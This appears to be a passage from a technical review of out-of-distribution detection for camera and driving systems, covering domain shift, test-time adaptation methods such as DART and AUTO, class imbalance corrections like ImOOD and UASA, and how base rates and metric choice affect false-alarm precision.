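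A public alternative from Li, Mavromatis and colleagues covers a much longer period, with more than 526,000 images taken by 22 fixed cameras in Bristol between 2021 and 2025. Each image comes with its time and location. The cameras monitor streetlights and took one picture an hour, so the data cannot be used to measure delays of seconds or minutes. They could be used to test whether a gated reference adapts to winter or raises an alarm that lasts until spring.

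The share of abnormal video matters most when judging false alarms. Of the 1,440 hours, 701 (49%) are OOD. If the rates for the learned hazard held across the whole collection, the 739 normal hours would produce about 1,180 false alerts and the 679 events would produce about 880 genuine alerts. More than half of all alerts would be false even in this unusually eventful footage. If events of the same average length filled only 5% of the time, there would be about 70 events and 2,190 false alerts, so only one alert in 25 would be genuine. At the same rate, thirty cameras filming normal streets would raise about 1,150 false alarms a day.

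## Changing conditions: when domain shift looks like novelty

An OOD score can rise because a familiar car appears at night or because an unfamiliar animal appears by day, and the two cannot be told apart from the score alone. Khalili and colleagues avoided this problem on their traffic cameras by counting sustained rain as an event to detect. A driving system cannot do this as easily, because it has to keep recognising cars in the rain.

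### Two definitions of the same task

Some systems should raise an alarm at any departure from their training conditions. If engineers have tested a driving system only by day and in dry weather, they do not know how accurate it is at night, so darkness alone is a reason to hand control to the driver. Other systems should raise an alarm only for unknown classes and keep recognising the known ones as conditions change. If a car is meant to drive at night, a detector that raises an alarm for every vehicle after sunset is useless. Researchers call a test of unknown classes "full-spectrum" if it also lets the conditions vary.

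In the invented example below, two detectors score pictures of cars, which are a known class, and deer, which are not.

| | Car, day | Car, night | Deer, day | Deer, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Detector B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With equal numbers of each kind of picture, and ties counted as half, the AUROC depends on what the test treats as OOD.

| Treated as ID | Treated as OOD | Detector A | Detector B |
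|---|---|---|---|
| Cars by day | Cars at night, all deer | 100% | 83% |
| All cars | All deer | 75% | 100% |
| Cars at night | Deer at night | 100% | 100% |

Detector A outperforms the other detector when any departure counts and does worse when only unknown classes count, although the scores are the same in both cases. AUROCs measured under the two definitions therefore cannot be compared. The bottom row shows a common shortcut, in which researchers apply the same change to every picture. Both detectors then look perfect, which hides that detector A scores a car at night as more novel than a deer by day.

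### The five scores on corrupted pictures

Bad weather, motion blur, dirt on the lens and failing sensors can all degrade the images from a car's cameras. Even a single altered pixel can noticeably change a detector's performance.

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested many detectors, including all five scores from the start of this report, on much more heavily damaged pictures. They applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, to pictures of both known and unknown classes. The figures are AUROC percentages, averaged over five collections of unknown-class pictures.

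| Score | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.94 | 72.81 | 75.29 | 61.62 |
| Energy | 85.52 | 76.15 | 76.79 | 64.31 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.57 | 26.25 | 69.98 | 59.21 |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.87 | 37.77 | 81.16 | 65.35 |
| ViM | 87.60 | 30.28 | 75.61 | 62.86 |

On ImageNet, the three scores that compare an input with stored training features fall far below chance, so corrupted pictures of known classes usually score as more novel than corrupted pictures of unknown classes. Lee and colleagues suggest that the stored features no longer match those of corrupted pictures. This explains why the ranking gets worse, but it does not by itself explain why the ranking reverses.

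The collapse also depends on the network. On CIFAR-100, the same three scores lose between 11 and 16 points, about as much as softmax and energy do. The CIFAR-100 network was trained with AugMix, which adds distorted versions of the training pictures, so corruption may move its features less.

In these main tests, every picture in a stream has the same type of corruption, as in the bottom row of the invented example. A separate test mixed clean and noisy pictures, which is closer to comparing a car at night with a deer by day. On a different ImageNet network, the AUROC in this test was 67% for softmax and 77% for energy.

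### A reference that follows the stream

One remedy is test-time adaptation, which uses the unlabelled inputs that arrive during operation to adjust the detector or the network itself. The method that Lee and colleagues propose, DART, leaves the network unchanged and moves the reference. It keeps two prototypes, which are average feature vectors for known and novel inputs. An input at distance d₁ from the known prototype and d₂ from the novel one gets the score

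s = d₁ / (d₁ + d₂)

which is written here so that a higher value means a more novel input.

DART has no labels, so it estimates them. It computes the softmax score of each input in the first batch, then splits the batch into two groups using Otsu's method, which finds the threshold that best separates the scores. Each group's average features become its first prototype. For every later batch, DART computes s, splits the inputs again, discards outliers and moves each prototype part of the way towards its group's new average. It does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because different corruptions disturb different layers.

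In an invented example, a single feature is 0 for cars and 4 for deer by day, and darkness adds 3 to both. The novelty score is the distance to the car prototype divided by the sum of the distances to the car and deer prototypes. If the prototypes stay at their daytime values, a car at night scores 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, and a deer scores 7/(7 + 3), or 0.70, so the car looks more novel than the deer. If both prototypes also move up by 3, the scores return to 0 for the car and 1 for the deer.

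This works if darkness falls slowly enough for the prototypes to keep up. If the car enters a tunnel instead, DART labels the cars novel and the deer known, then updates the prototypes with these wrong labels, so the mistake persists. To correct such reversals, DART regularly compares the prototypes with the average features of inputs that softmax classifies as known. It swaps the two prototypes if the known one is more than twice as far from this average as the novel one and points in a less similar direction. The correction relies on softmax being right more often than not, so it is a modest safeguard when softmax's AUROC is 62%.

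DART averages 89.05% AUROC on corrupted ImageNet pictures, compared with 80.01% for the best alternative. Its AUROC varies widely between collections, with 99.43% on pictures of textures but only 66.63% on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen because they mislead classifiers. On the mixture of clean and noisy pictures, it reaches 94%. On corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, another adaptive method, OODD, has a higher AUROC (83.56% against 77.69%), but DART has a slightly lower FPR95 and needs less memory.

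These results depend on a steady supply of novel inputs, which made up half of every batch in the main tests. A street camera may record nothing novel for days, but Otsu's method still splits every batch in two. The novel prototype could then come to represent cars in shadow, for example. Conversely, if scaffolding appears in every frame for 12 hours, no normal frames remain, and DART assigns some of the scaffolding frames to the known group, which contaminates the known prototype.

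Lee and colleagues acknowledge that batches with very unequal numbers of familiar and novel inputs can destabilise the prototypes. They report that tracking stays reliable with as little as 1% novel inputs, provided a special initialisation has stabilised it first. On a camera that runs all day, 1% is still more than 14 minutes of novel video. DART also relies on the novel inputs resembling each other. When the researchers mixed all five sets of novel images, its AUROC on clean ImageNet fell to 68%.

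### Retraining the network during use

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *AUTO*, go further and change the network's weights as inputs arrive. Their method starts from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the top softmax probability on training pictures and sets two limits:

upper limit = μ + k₁σ, lower limit = μ − k₂σ

AUTO treats an input that scores above the upper limit as known and one that scores below the lower limit as unknown. Each supposed unknown triggers a small training step, which trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly across the known classes for that input. The same step trains it to keep classifying a stored set of pictures correctly, one per known class, and to keep predicting the same classes as the original network. Each supposed known input replaces the stored picture of its predicted class.

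The memory is essential. Without updates, a network trained on CIFAR-100 accepts 83.53% of unknown pictures at the usual threshold and classifies 77.51% of known ones correctly. Training on the supposed unknowns alone reduces the share accepted to 60.26%, but accuracy falls to 65.92%. Training with all three aims reduces the share accepted to 11.85%, with accuracy at 77.90%.

Both kinds of mistake can reinforce themselves. For the CIFAR-100 network, μ is 0.9977 and σ is 0.0111. With k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 3, values chosen here for illustration, the limits are 0.9988 and 0.964. If the network classifies a deer as a pedestrian with a probability of 0.999, above the upper limit, the deer becomes the only pedestrian example in the memory, and later updates train the network to classify deer as pedestrians. If it recognises a car at night with a probability of 0.90, below the lower limit, AUTO treats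 the car as unknown and trains the network to be less confident about such cars. The consistency term does not prevent this, because it is zero as long as the predicted class stays the same. Rare known classes, which the next section covers, may face the same risk.

The main experiments do not test the second mistake, because their known pictures come from the ordinary test sets, with no change in conditions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that OOD inputs can contaminate the memory, and they varied the share of unknown pictures in the stream. The table shows the percentage of unknown pictures accepted.

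| Unknown collection | No updates | 10% unknown | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 81.50 | 77.80 | 52.87 | 47.54 | 46.34 | 42.12 |
| Textures | 78.55 | 44.86 | 23.05 | 19.11 | 16.49 | 23.50 |

On Textures, AUTO gets worse when the share of unknown pictures rises from 70% to 90%, which is consistent with contamination. The low shares on the left side of the table matter more for a camera, because most streams contain far less than 10% novelty. Even at 10%, AUTO barely improves on an unchanged network for Places365.

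An update makes processing about 3.4 times slower, but at roughly 17 milliseconds per picture, it still fits within the 40 milliseconds between frames at 25 frames a second. Repetition could be a bigger problem than speed, because an unknown object that stays in view for an hour would supply up to 90,000 nearly identical training examples.

More recent evidence suggests that the filtering problem remains unsolved. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) found that methods that adapt to changed conditions while unknown classes are present let some OOD data into their updates. These methods also struggle to balance recognising known classes with rejecting unknown ones.

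### Temp-SCONE: keeping confidence steady over time

Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Temp-SCONE*, define OOD as unknown classes only. They extend SCONE, an earlier method that trains on labelled known pictures and an unlabelled mixture of known, altered and unknown ones. SCONE pushes the energy of as many pictures in the mixture as possible above zero, while keeping most labelled known pictures below a negative margin η and limiting the classification error. A noisy picture of a dog should then have low energy, as clean pictures of dogs do, and a picture of an unknown class should have energy above zero.

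Temp-SCONE adds a penalty based on average thresholded confidence (ATC), the share of inputs whose confidence is below a threshold δ. ATC was designed to estimate a classifier's error on unlabeled data. If the classifier mislabels 10% of validation pictures, engineers choose δ so that 10% of all validation pictures have confidence below it. If 30% of new pictures have confidence below δ, the estimated error is 30%.

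At each time step t, Temp-SCONE computes a confidence measure s for the clean known pictures and another for the altered ones. The penalty is

w × [max(0, s_clean(t−1) − s_clean(t)) + max(0, s_altered(t) − s_altered(t−1))]

where the weight w depends on the size of the drift. Naiknaware and colleagues describe the two parts as penalising a fall in confidence on clean pictures and a rise in confidence on altered ones. But ATC, as they define it, rises when confidence falls, so with ATC the two parts do the reverse. On either reading, half of the penalty discourages a change that looks desirable, either more confidence on clean pictures or more confidence on altered pictures of known classes. Training also needs to know which pictures are clean and which are altered, and a live stream does not supply that information.

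Two of the test collections are ordered by time. CLEAR divides its pictures into ten periods, and Yearbook divides about a century of portraits of American high-school students into seven. The known classes also appear with added noise or blur. The unknown pictures come from separate collections, such as Places365 for CLEAR and the face collection FairFace for Yearbook, so a detector may succeed by telling the collections apart, as in the far-OOD clip tests.

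Naiknaware and colleagues present the results on these collections as curves and report better accuracy on noisy images than with SCONE. The results for OOD detection are less conclusive. They describe the CLEAR results as mixed for a convolutional network and better than SCONE's in later periods for a vision transformer.

They also report results for a sequence of four unrelated collections, where they expect no benefit. With Places365 as the unknown collection and added noise, FPR95 at the third step is 82.08% for SCONE, 82.44% for Temp-SCONE with ATC and 77.96% for Temp-SCONE with average confidence. With house numbers instead, it is 82.00%, 88.52% and 88.40%, in the same order. At the second step, the convolutional network correctly classifies only about 5% of pictures from ten known classes, which is worse than guessing. Mismatched labels are a likelier cause than drift, since the second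 collection has different classes from the first.

### T-QPM: adding captions

Naiknaware and Sekeh (2026), in *T-QPM*, combine ATC with CLIP, and their detector requires a caption for every test picture. It computes four similarities:

- the picture and the names of the known classes (S₁)
- the picture's class probabilities and the typical probabilities for known pictures in the current period (S₂)
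- the caption and the names of the known classes (S₃)
- the caption's class probabilities and the same typical probabilities (S₄)

The combined score, which is higher for familiar inputs, is

S = S₁ + βS₂ − γS₃ − ηS₄

The score subtracts the caption terms because a caption can resemble a known class even when its picture does not. However, an accurate caption such as "a car on a road" also lowers the score of a familiar car. Street cameras do not supply captions, so another model would have to write them, and it could give an unknown object a familiar name.

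Training combines three losses. The first is the classification error on clean and corrupted images. The second is the difference |S(x) − S(x̃)| between the scores of an image x and its corrupted version x̃. The third is the absolute change in ATC since the previous period, measured separately for clean and corrupted images. Using the absolute change avoids the problem of direction in Temp-SCONE. This third loss is meant to keep a threshold chosen in the first period valid in later periods.

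The published description is inconsistent. It says training adjusts only β and η, but neither affects the classification loss, so that loss could not affect training. Yet removing it lowers AUROC from 97.81% to 93.01%. The experiments section mentions a trainable projection module, which may explain the drop, but then the method has more than two trained parameters. That section also includes a fourth loss, for OOD inputs, that is missing from the stated total loss.

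Two FPR95 figures for the same test disagree, possibly because of the fourth loss. With CLEAR100 as the known collection and COCO as the unknown one, FPR95 is 17.42% in the main results but 10.28% for the full model in the study of the losses. In that study, removing the fourth loss raises it to 16.82%, close to the main result, and removing the ATC loss raises it to 24.92%.

| FPR95, CLEAR100 against COCO | Early period | Late period |
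|---|---|---|
| MCM (class names only) | 31.10 | 39.30 |
| LoCoOp (learned prompts) | 24.80 | 30.80 |
| DPM (class names and typical probabilities) | 41.53 | 46.73 |
| T-QPM | 17.42 | 20.51 |

The reported figures show T-QPM detecting more unknown pictures and losing less accuracy over time, but at least some of the figures in the comparison were probably calculated rather than measured, because they follow patterns that measurements would not produce. On CLEAR100, MCM's FPR95 rises by exactly 8.20 points from the early to the late period with all five unknown collections, and LoCoOp's rises by exactly 6.00. When Naiknaware and Sekeh switch to a version of CLIP that divides pictures into larger patches, all 60 FPR95 figures for these two methods increase by exactly 2.00 points. On Core50, another of the known collections, the switch multiplies T-QPM's figures by 1.10 in the early period and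 1.12 in the late period, after rounding. The comparison needs an independent rerun before anyone relies on it.

The results also do not test the fixed threshold that the ATC loss is meant to protect, because AUROC uses no threshold and FPR95 uses a new one for each test. A direct test would measure the share of known pictures that raise an alarm in later periods at the original threshold.

### Time steps that are not video frames

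A time step in CLEAR or Yearbook is a collection of separate pictures from one period. In Core50, it is a recording session with its own background and lighting. None of these steps is a video frame, and neither method uses motion or the order of frames within a step. DART's stream also consists of separate pictures, with corruption added artificially.

These experiments can therefore show whether a detector copes with slow changes in appearance, such as new car models or a different season, when it receives labelled examples in each period. They cannot show whether its alarms flicker, how quickly it detects an unknown object or how it responds as headlights come on at dusk. *Ego4OOD* (2026) measures domain shift in real video, but it tests recognition of known actions, not detection of unknown ones. A suitable test would score detectors on continuous footage of the same street by day and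 at night, with known and unknown objects in both recordings.

### Departures that do no harm

One objection to flagging every departure from the training data is that an OOD input may not cause a failure. *Temp-SCONE* reports that a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 83.2% of clean pictures and 81.9% of blurred ones, but only 34.6% of noisy ones. A detector that flagged blur and noise equally would be right under the broad definition, but nearly all its blur alarms would be for a change that hardly affects this network. Blur lowers the accuracy of the convolutional network in the same experiments from 94% to 74%, so whether a departure is harmless also depends on the network.

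A monitor may still need to warn when nothing has gone wrong. Engineers know that blur is harmless to the transformer only because they tested it on labelled blurred pictures. In untested conditions, a model that has been correct so far may start to make errors, and the system usually has no way to check which of its answers are correct. A car that mistakes a deer for a pedestrian may brake correctly, but its makers still need to know that it does not recognise deer.

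Separate warnings would suit these cases better than one score. A score for the whole frame, accumulated over time, can detect darkness or a dirty lens and make the car slow down. A score for each object can flag an unknown animal, using a threshold that engineers have checked on known objects in the same conditions. Checking the threshold for night driving requires labelled night-time footage of ordinary cars.

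## Unequal classes and rare novel events

Ordinary cars are easy to film in large numbers, but ambulances are scarce. A network trained on few ambulances tends to give them low confidence, so an OOD detector can mistake them for something new. This problem comes from class imbalance, the unequal numbers of training examples among the known classes. A second imbalance is between known and novel objects in the stream. If novel objects appear in one frame out of a thousand, most alarms can be false even when the detector's AUROC is high. Collecting more pictures of ambulances helps the network recognise them but does not change this second imbalance.

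### The bias against rare classes

A dataset is long-tailed if a few classes supply most of the examples and many classes have only a handful. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined the mistakes of three detectors on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. The known pictures that the detectors rejected tended to come from rare classes. When the detectors accepted an unknown picture, the classifier tended to assign it to a common class.

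Their framework, ImOOD, traces both mistakes to one term. Let i mean that picture x belongs to some known class, and let P(y) be the share of known training pictures in class y. The classifier estimates P(y|x, i), the probability of class y for a known picture, and the detector estimates P(i|x), the probability that the picture is known. Multiplying them gives

P(y|x) = P(y|x, i) × P(i|x)

To find what equal classes would have given, ImOOD divides by P(y), which removes the advantage of common classes:

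P_bal(y|x) = γ_y(x) × P(y|x) / P(y)

The factor γ_y(x) equals 1/K, where K is the number of known classes, if pictures within each class look the same in the balanced and the actual training data. Adding up the classes gives

P_bal(i|x) = β(x) × P(i|x), with β(x) = Σ γ_y(x) × P(y|x, i) / P(y)

When all classes are equally common, β is 1 and there is no bias. Otherwise, β is large when the classifier favours a rare class and small when it favours a common one. In the invented example below, cars make up 90% of the training pictures, buses 9% and ambulances 1%, and γ is 1/3.

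| Picture | Car, bus, ambulance | β | Probability of being known | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 20.8 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Deer | 0.95, 0.05, 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Before the correction, the ambulance looks more novel than the deer. The last column multiplies the odds, P/(1 − P), by β, which is exact if only the shares of the known classes change. ImOOD multiplies the probability itself, which would give the ambulance an impossible value of 6.2. Its proof assumes that each picture is equally common in the balanced and the actual data, but a collection with more ambulances contains more pictures of ambulances. Liu and colleagues keep the product and add a training penalty when it exceeds 1. The bias has the same direction whether β multiplies the odds or the probability.

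The correction relies on the classifier, so an ambulance that the classifier gives a 0.95 probability of being a car gets the deer's β, and a deer that resembles an ambulance gets the ambulance's β.

ImOOD applies β only during training. It subtracts from the detector's logit g(x) the amount

Δ(x) = log[(β(x) − 1) × exp(g(x)) + β(x)]

before computing the loss. For a known picture from a rare class, Δ is positive, so the detector has to produce a higher g to reach the same loss. For an unknown picture that the classifier assigns to a common class, Δ is negative, and training pushes g lower. The finished detector then runs without β.

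### Results on long-tailed pictures

In the long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the largest class has 100 times as many training pictures as the smallest. The table shows AUROC percentages. Outlier exposure uses an auxiliary set of unknown pictures and trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on them. PASCL and COCL are earlier methods designed for unequal classes.

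| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.28 | 61.00 | 53.81 |
| Outlier exposure | 89.77 | 72.91 | 66.33 |
| PASCL | 90.99 | 73.32 | 68.00 |
| PASCL with ImOOD | 92.93 | 74.23 | 74.69 |
| COCL | 93.28 | 78.25 | 73.87 |
| COCL with ImOOD | 93.55 | 78.50 | 75.84 |

Much of the gap between softmax and the other methods probably comes from the auxiliary images, which make up half of every ImOOD training batch. ImOOD helps most clearly on ImageNet, where it adds 6.7 points to PASCL. On the CIFAR collections it adds only about a quarter of a point to COCL, roughly as much as results vary between training runs. Even the best version accepts 75% of unknown ImageNet images when it accepts 95% of known ones.

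Comparing two imbalance ratios gives more direct evidence that imbalance harms detection. When the ratio on CIFAR-10 falls from 100 to 50, the AUROC of outlier exposure rises from 89.77% to 93.13%, and the share of unknowns it accepts falls from 34.65% to 24.73%. Some of this improvement may come from the larger training set, since a lower ratio leaves more pictures in the rare classes.

The experiments support the training method better than they support the formula. Without any correction, the CIFAR-10 detector has an AUROC of 90.06%. Applying the correction with a constant γ to a finished detector, without retraining, raises this slightly to 90.34%, but training with a constant γ lowers it to 89.75%. Training with the correction improves AUROC only when the network learns γ, whose values the theory barely constrains. Learning one value for each class gives 92.04%, and letting the values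 also depend on the picture gives 92.23%.

Large pretrained models do not remove the difficulty. A detector based on CLIP reached 72.05% on the ImageNet test, below both versions of ImOOD. In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) still describe frequent detection errors and poor accuracy on rare classes as common results of long-tailed training. Their method links similar images in a graph. *MARVEL* (2026), which works on medical images, uses separate parts of the network for outlier detection and classification.

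### UASA: unequal classes in a new domain

Class sizes and appearance can change together. *Your Data Is Not Perfect* (Fang, Easwaran and colleagues, 2024) combines the two problems in a task called class-imbalanced cross-domain OOD detection. The system receives labelled pictures from a source domain, such as paintings, and unlabelled pictures from a target domain, such as photographs. It has to classify the target pictures that belong to known classes and reject the rest, although class sizes may differ within and between the domains.

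Their network, UASA, learns one prototype m_c for each known class from the source pictures. The prototypes are the weights of the classifier's last layer, and the class probabilities are

p(c|x) = exp(m_c · x / σ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ · x / σ)

With σ at 0.05, a class whose similarity m · x is 0.1 higher than another's is 7.4 times as probable.

To align the domains, UASA stores the features of all target pictures alongside the prototypes. It compares each target picture with all of these and trains the network to concentrate the similarities on a few of them. The features of a photographed car can then move towards the car prototype or towards the features of other photographed cars. The features of an unknown animal can move towards those of similar animals without matching a known class.

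UASA rejects a picture when the entropy of its class probabilities exceeds a threshold. It groups the target pictures by predicted class and derives each group's threshold from the group's average entropy. A higher threshold makes UASA accept more pictures as known, although Fang and colleagues argue that it helps catch unknown pictures with high entropy. A higher threshold more plausibly helps by keeping UASA from rejecting pictures from rare known classes that the network is usually unsure about. The printed formula also cannot be right, because it never gives a threshold above zero. Entropy is never below zero, so UASA would reject almost every picture if it used that formula.

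The last part is meant to counter class imbalance. It clusters the target images and pulls together pairs with the same predicted label, giving more weight to confident pairs. On the 12-class dataset VisDA-C, removing the clustering module lowers the average result by 4.9 points, but removing its loss lowers it by only 1.0. As described, the module affects the network only through that loss, so the two experiments should agree.

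### What the HOS results can show

Fang and colleagues measure performance with HOS, the harmonic mean of two percentages:

HOS = 2 × OS* × UNK / (OS* + UNK)

OS* is the average accuracy over the known classes, so a class with ten pictures counts as much as a class with a thousand. Wrongly rejecting a known picture counts as an error. UNK is the share of unknown pictures that the system rejects. HOS is the harmonic mean of the two, so a system with 90% on one and 10% on the other has an HOS of 18%. High accuracy on known pictures therefore can't make up for failing to reject unknown ones. Unlike AUROC, HOS depends on the threshold, so a low value can result from a badly placed threshold as well as a poor ranking.

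DomainNet has 345 classes in four styles, with 45 classes known and 300 unknown. The VisDA-C columns below cover nine known classes at two ratios of largest to smallest class size. ODIN, an image method, rescales the logits and slightly alters the picture before computing softmax. OVANet is an earlier domain-adaptation method.

| Method | DomainNet, mean of 12 tasks | VisDA-C, ratio 100 | VisDA-C, ratio 5 |
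|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 19.38 | 25.32 | 20.87 |
| ODIN | 21.90 | 18.52 | 28.40 |
| Energy | 36.18 | 32.19 | 23.52 |
| OVANet | 66.41 | 46.40 | 50.84 |
| UASA | 70.04 | 54.11 | 54.29 |

The gap of more than 50 points between softmax and UASA on DomainNet is an unfair comparison of the scores because UASA trains on the unlabelled target pictures, including the unknown ones it must later reject, and plain softmax scoring does not. OVANet is a better comparison, and UASA's mean lead over it is 3.6 points. The paper highlights a lead of 9.06 points, but this comes from a single task, paintings to photographs, and the lead from clip art to paintings is only 0.09 points.

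The VisDA-C results do not isolate the harm caused by class imbalance. Softmax and energy do better when the classes are very unequal, while ODIN does worse. Across all twelve methods, the mean HOS is 39.6 at a ratio of 100 and 40.7 at a ratio of 5. With ten known classes, however, softmax does worse when the classes are very unequal, scoring 27.92 at a ratio of 100 and 33.42 at a ratio of 5.

Fang and colleagues also tested balanced classes on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. UASA's mean rises from 61.14 to 74.36, but two older methods, STA and OSBP, each fall by about ten points, although Fang and colleagues state that all methods do better with balanced classes. The balanced test follows a different protocol, so these changes don't measure the effect of balance alone.

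### Long-tailed video remains untested

All of these experiments use still images, and Fang and colleagues leave video to future work. Apparently no one has published a test of OOD detection on long-tailed video data, so it is unknown whether the corrections work on video.

The nearest test uses single frames from medical video. In *EndoOOD*, Tan, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a network on frames from a capsule camera that patients swallow. They treated eleven disease classes as known and three anatomical classes as unknown. To counter class imbalance, they softened the probabilities of common classes more than those of rare ones. At the best of three settings, this raised AUROC from 93.03% to 93.06% and lowered FPR95 from 34.70% to 32.08%, but another setting raised FPR95 to 37.59%. The choice of score mattered much more. Softmax had an AUROC of 76.84%, while ViM had 92.49% without any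 correction for class size. None of the methods used the order of the frames.

Video benchmarks often remove class imbalance before testing. According to *M3OOD*, the EPIC-Kitchens subset used in the clip experiments keeps only the eight largest action classes. In *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, every known action has few examples, so none is much more common than the others.

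*Gen2Balance* (2026) describes two long-tailed collections of clips, K100-LT and UCF-LT, cut down from Kinetics-400 and UCF-101 so that the smallest class has five training clips, but it built them to study the recognition of known actions. *The Role of Video Generation in Enhancing Data-Limited Action Understanding* (2025) covers long-tailed recognition and the detection of abnormal actions, but in separate experiments. Rebalancing, the usual remedy for unequal classes, may also transfer poorly. *A Study on Action Detection in the Wild* (2019) found that simply rebalancing a very unequal video collection lowered performance on known actions.

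UCF-LT could support a direct test if researchers held out some actions as unknown and reported false alarms for each known class. They would have to choose the pretrained network carefully, because an action with only five clips in the final training set is not rare for a network that has already learned from hundreds. They would also have to count separate recordings instead of frames, because a thousand frames of one ambulance provide only one example of an ambulance.

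### Ninety novel frames in an hour

Because novel events are rare, most of the frames a detector flags can be normal, even if it was trained on equal classes. Suppose a camera records 90,000 frames in an hour, and an unknown object is in view for 90 of them, or 3.6 seconds. If the detector flags 80% of the novel frames and 5% of the normal ones, it flags 72 novel frames and about 4,500 normal ones. Its precision, the share of flagged frames that are novel, is 1.6%.

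Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the base rate, TPR is the share of novel frames flagged, and FPR is the share of normal frames flagged. The same detector's precision varies greatly with the base rate.

| Novel frames in the stream | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

This detector is good by the usual standard, with an AUROC of 96% if its scores follow normal distributions with equal variance. Raising the threshold until it flags 0.1% of normal frames cuts false flags to about 90 an hour, but the detector then catches only 27% of the novel frames, and precision is still 21%.

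Measurements agree with this arithmetic. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) ran one detector on three pools of data linked to US economic announcements. Precision was 100% and 91% on two pools in which at least 82% of items were positive. On the third, where 10.5% were positive, precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule predicted and far below the 95.5% average of the first two. The Bayes' rule prediction assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same. It may differ on a new street, so engineers have to measure it again there.

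A low base rate can also change which detector is preferable. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which studies the detection of AI-generated pictures, an ensemble had 9.4 times the false-positive rate of a single detector. If 1% of pictures were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

This effect is hard to see in surveillance datasets because the share of anomalous frames is high and varies widely. In the four datasets that Rashidi used, between 5.9% and 82% of test frames were anomalous. A detector that flagged frames at random would have a precision of 82% on the dataset with the most anomalies.

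### When AUROC is not enough

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing scores before anyone knows where the detector will run. But it averages over all thresholds, including many no operator would use. Suppose detector A ranks 45 of the 90 novel frames above every normal frame and scatters the other 45 at random among the normal frames. Detector B ranks all 90 just above three quarters of the normal frames. Both have an AUROC of 75%. Detector A can catch half the novel frames with no false alarms, whereas B has to flag about 22,500 normal frames before it catches any.

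AUPR gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, so it favours detector A. But *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that imbalance alone is no reason to prefer AUPR. If missing a novel object is far worse than a false alarm, the novel frames with low scores matter most, and raising those scores improves AUPR only a little. AUPR also favours groups in which positives are common. In one of the paper's simulations, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of another, and choosing models by AUPR lowered the AUROC for the 1% group. By the same reasoning, choosing a detector by its AUPR over many cameras could improve detection next to building sites but worsen it on quiet streets.

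The timing of events can also distort AUROC. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of software agents that act step by step, labelled the later part of each anomaly-free run as anomalous. One detector reached an AUROC of 67.5% because its score drifted over time. A detector on a street camera could get a similarly inflated AUROC if most of the novel events in the test happened after dusk. The benchmark therefore compares normal and abnormal scores from the same moment in a run. It also reports errors at a fixed threshold and the delay before an alarm.

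The number of false alarms per hour shows how much work a deployed detector creates. Engineers can measure it on ordinary footage without knowing how often novel objects appear. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, but calculating it requires an estimate of the base rate, as in the New York traffic camera example. Neither measure counts missed events, so a detector that never raises an alarm would have zero false alarms per hour despite missing every event.

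Rare known classes can cause a disproportionate share of false alarms. If ambulances appear in 450 of the 90,000 frames and the detector flags 60% of those, they produce 270 false flags, nearly four times the 72 correct ones. The overall false-positive rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points, so engineers would notice the problem only by counting false alarms for each class. They could set a separate threshold for frames classified as ambulances, but a conformal threshold at the 5% level needs at least 19 held-out examples, each showing a different ambulance.
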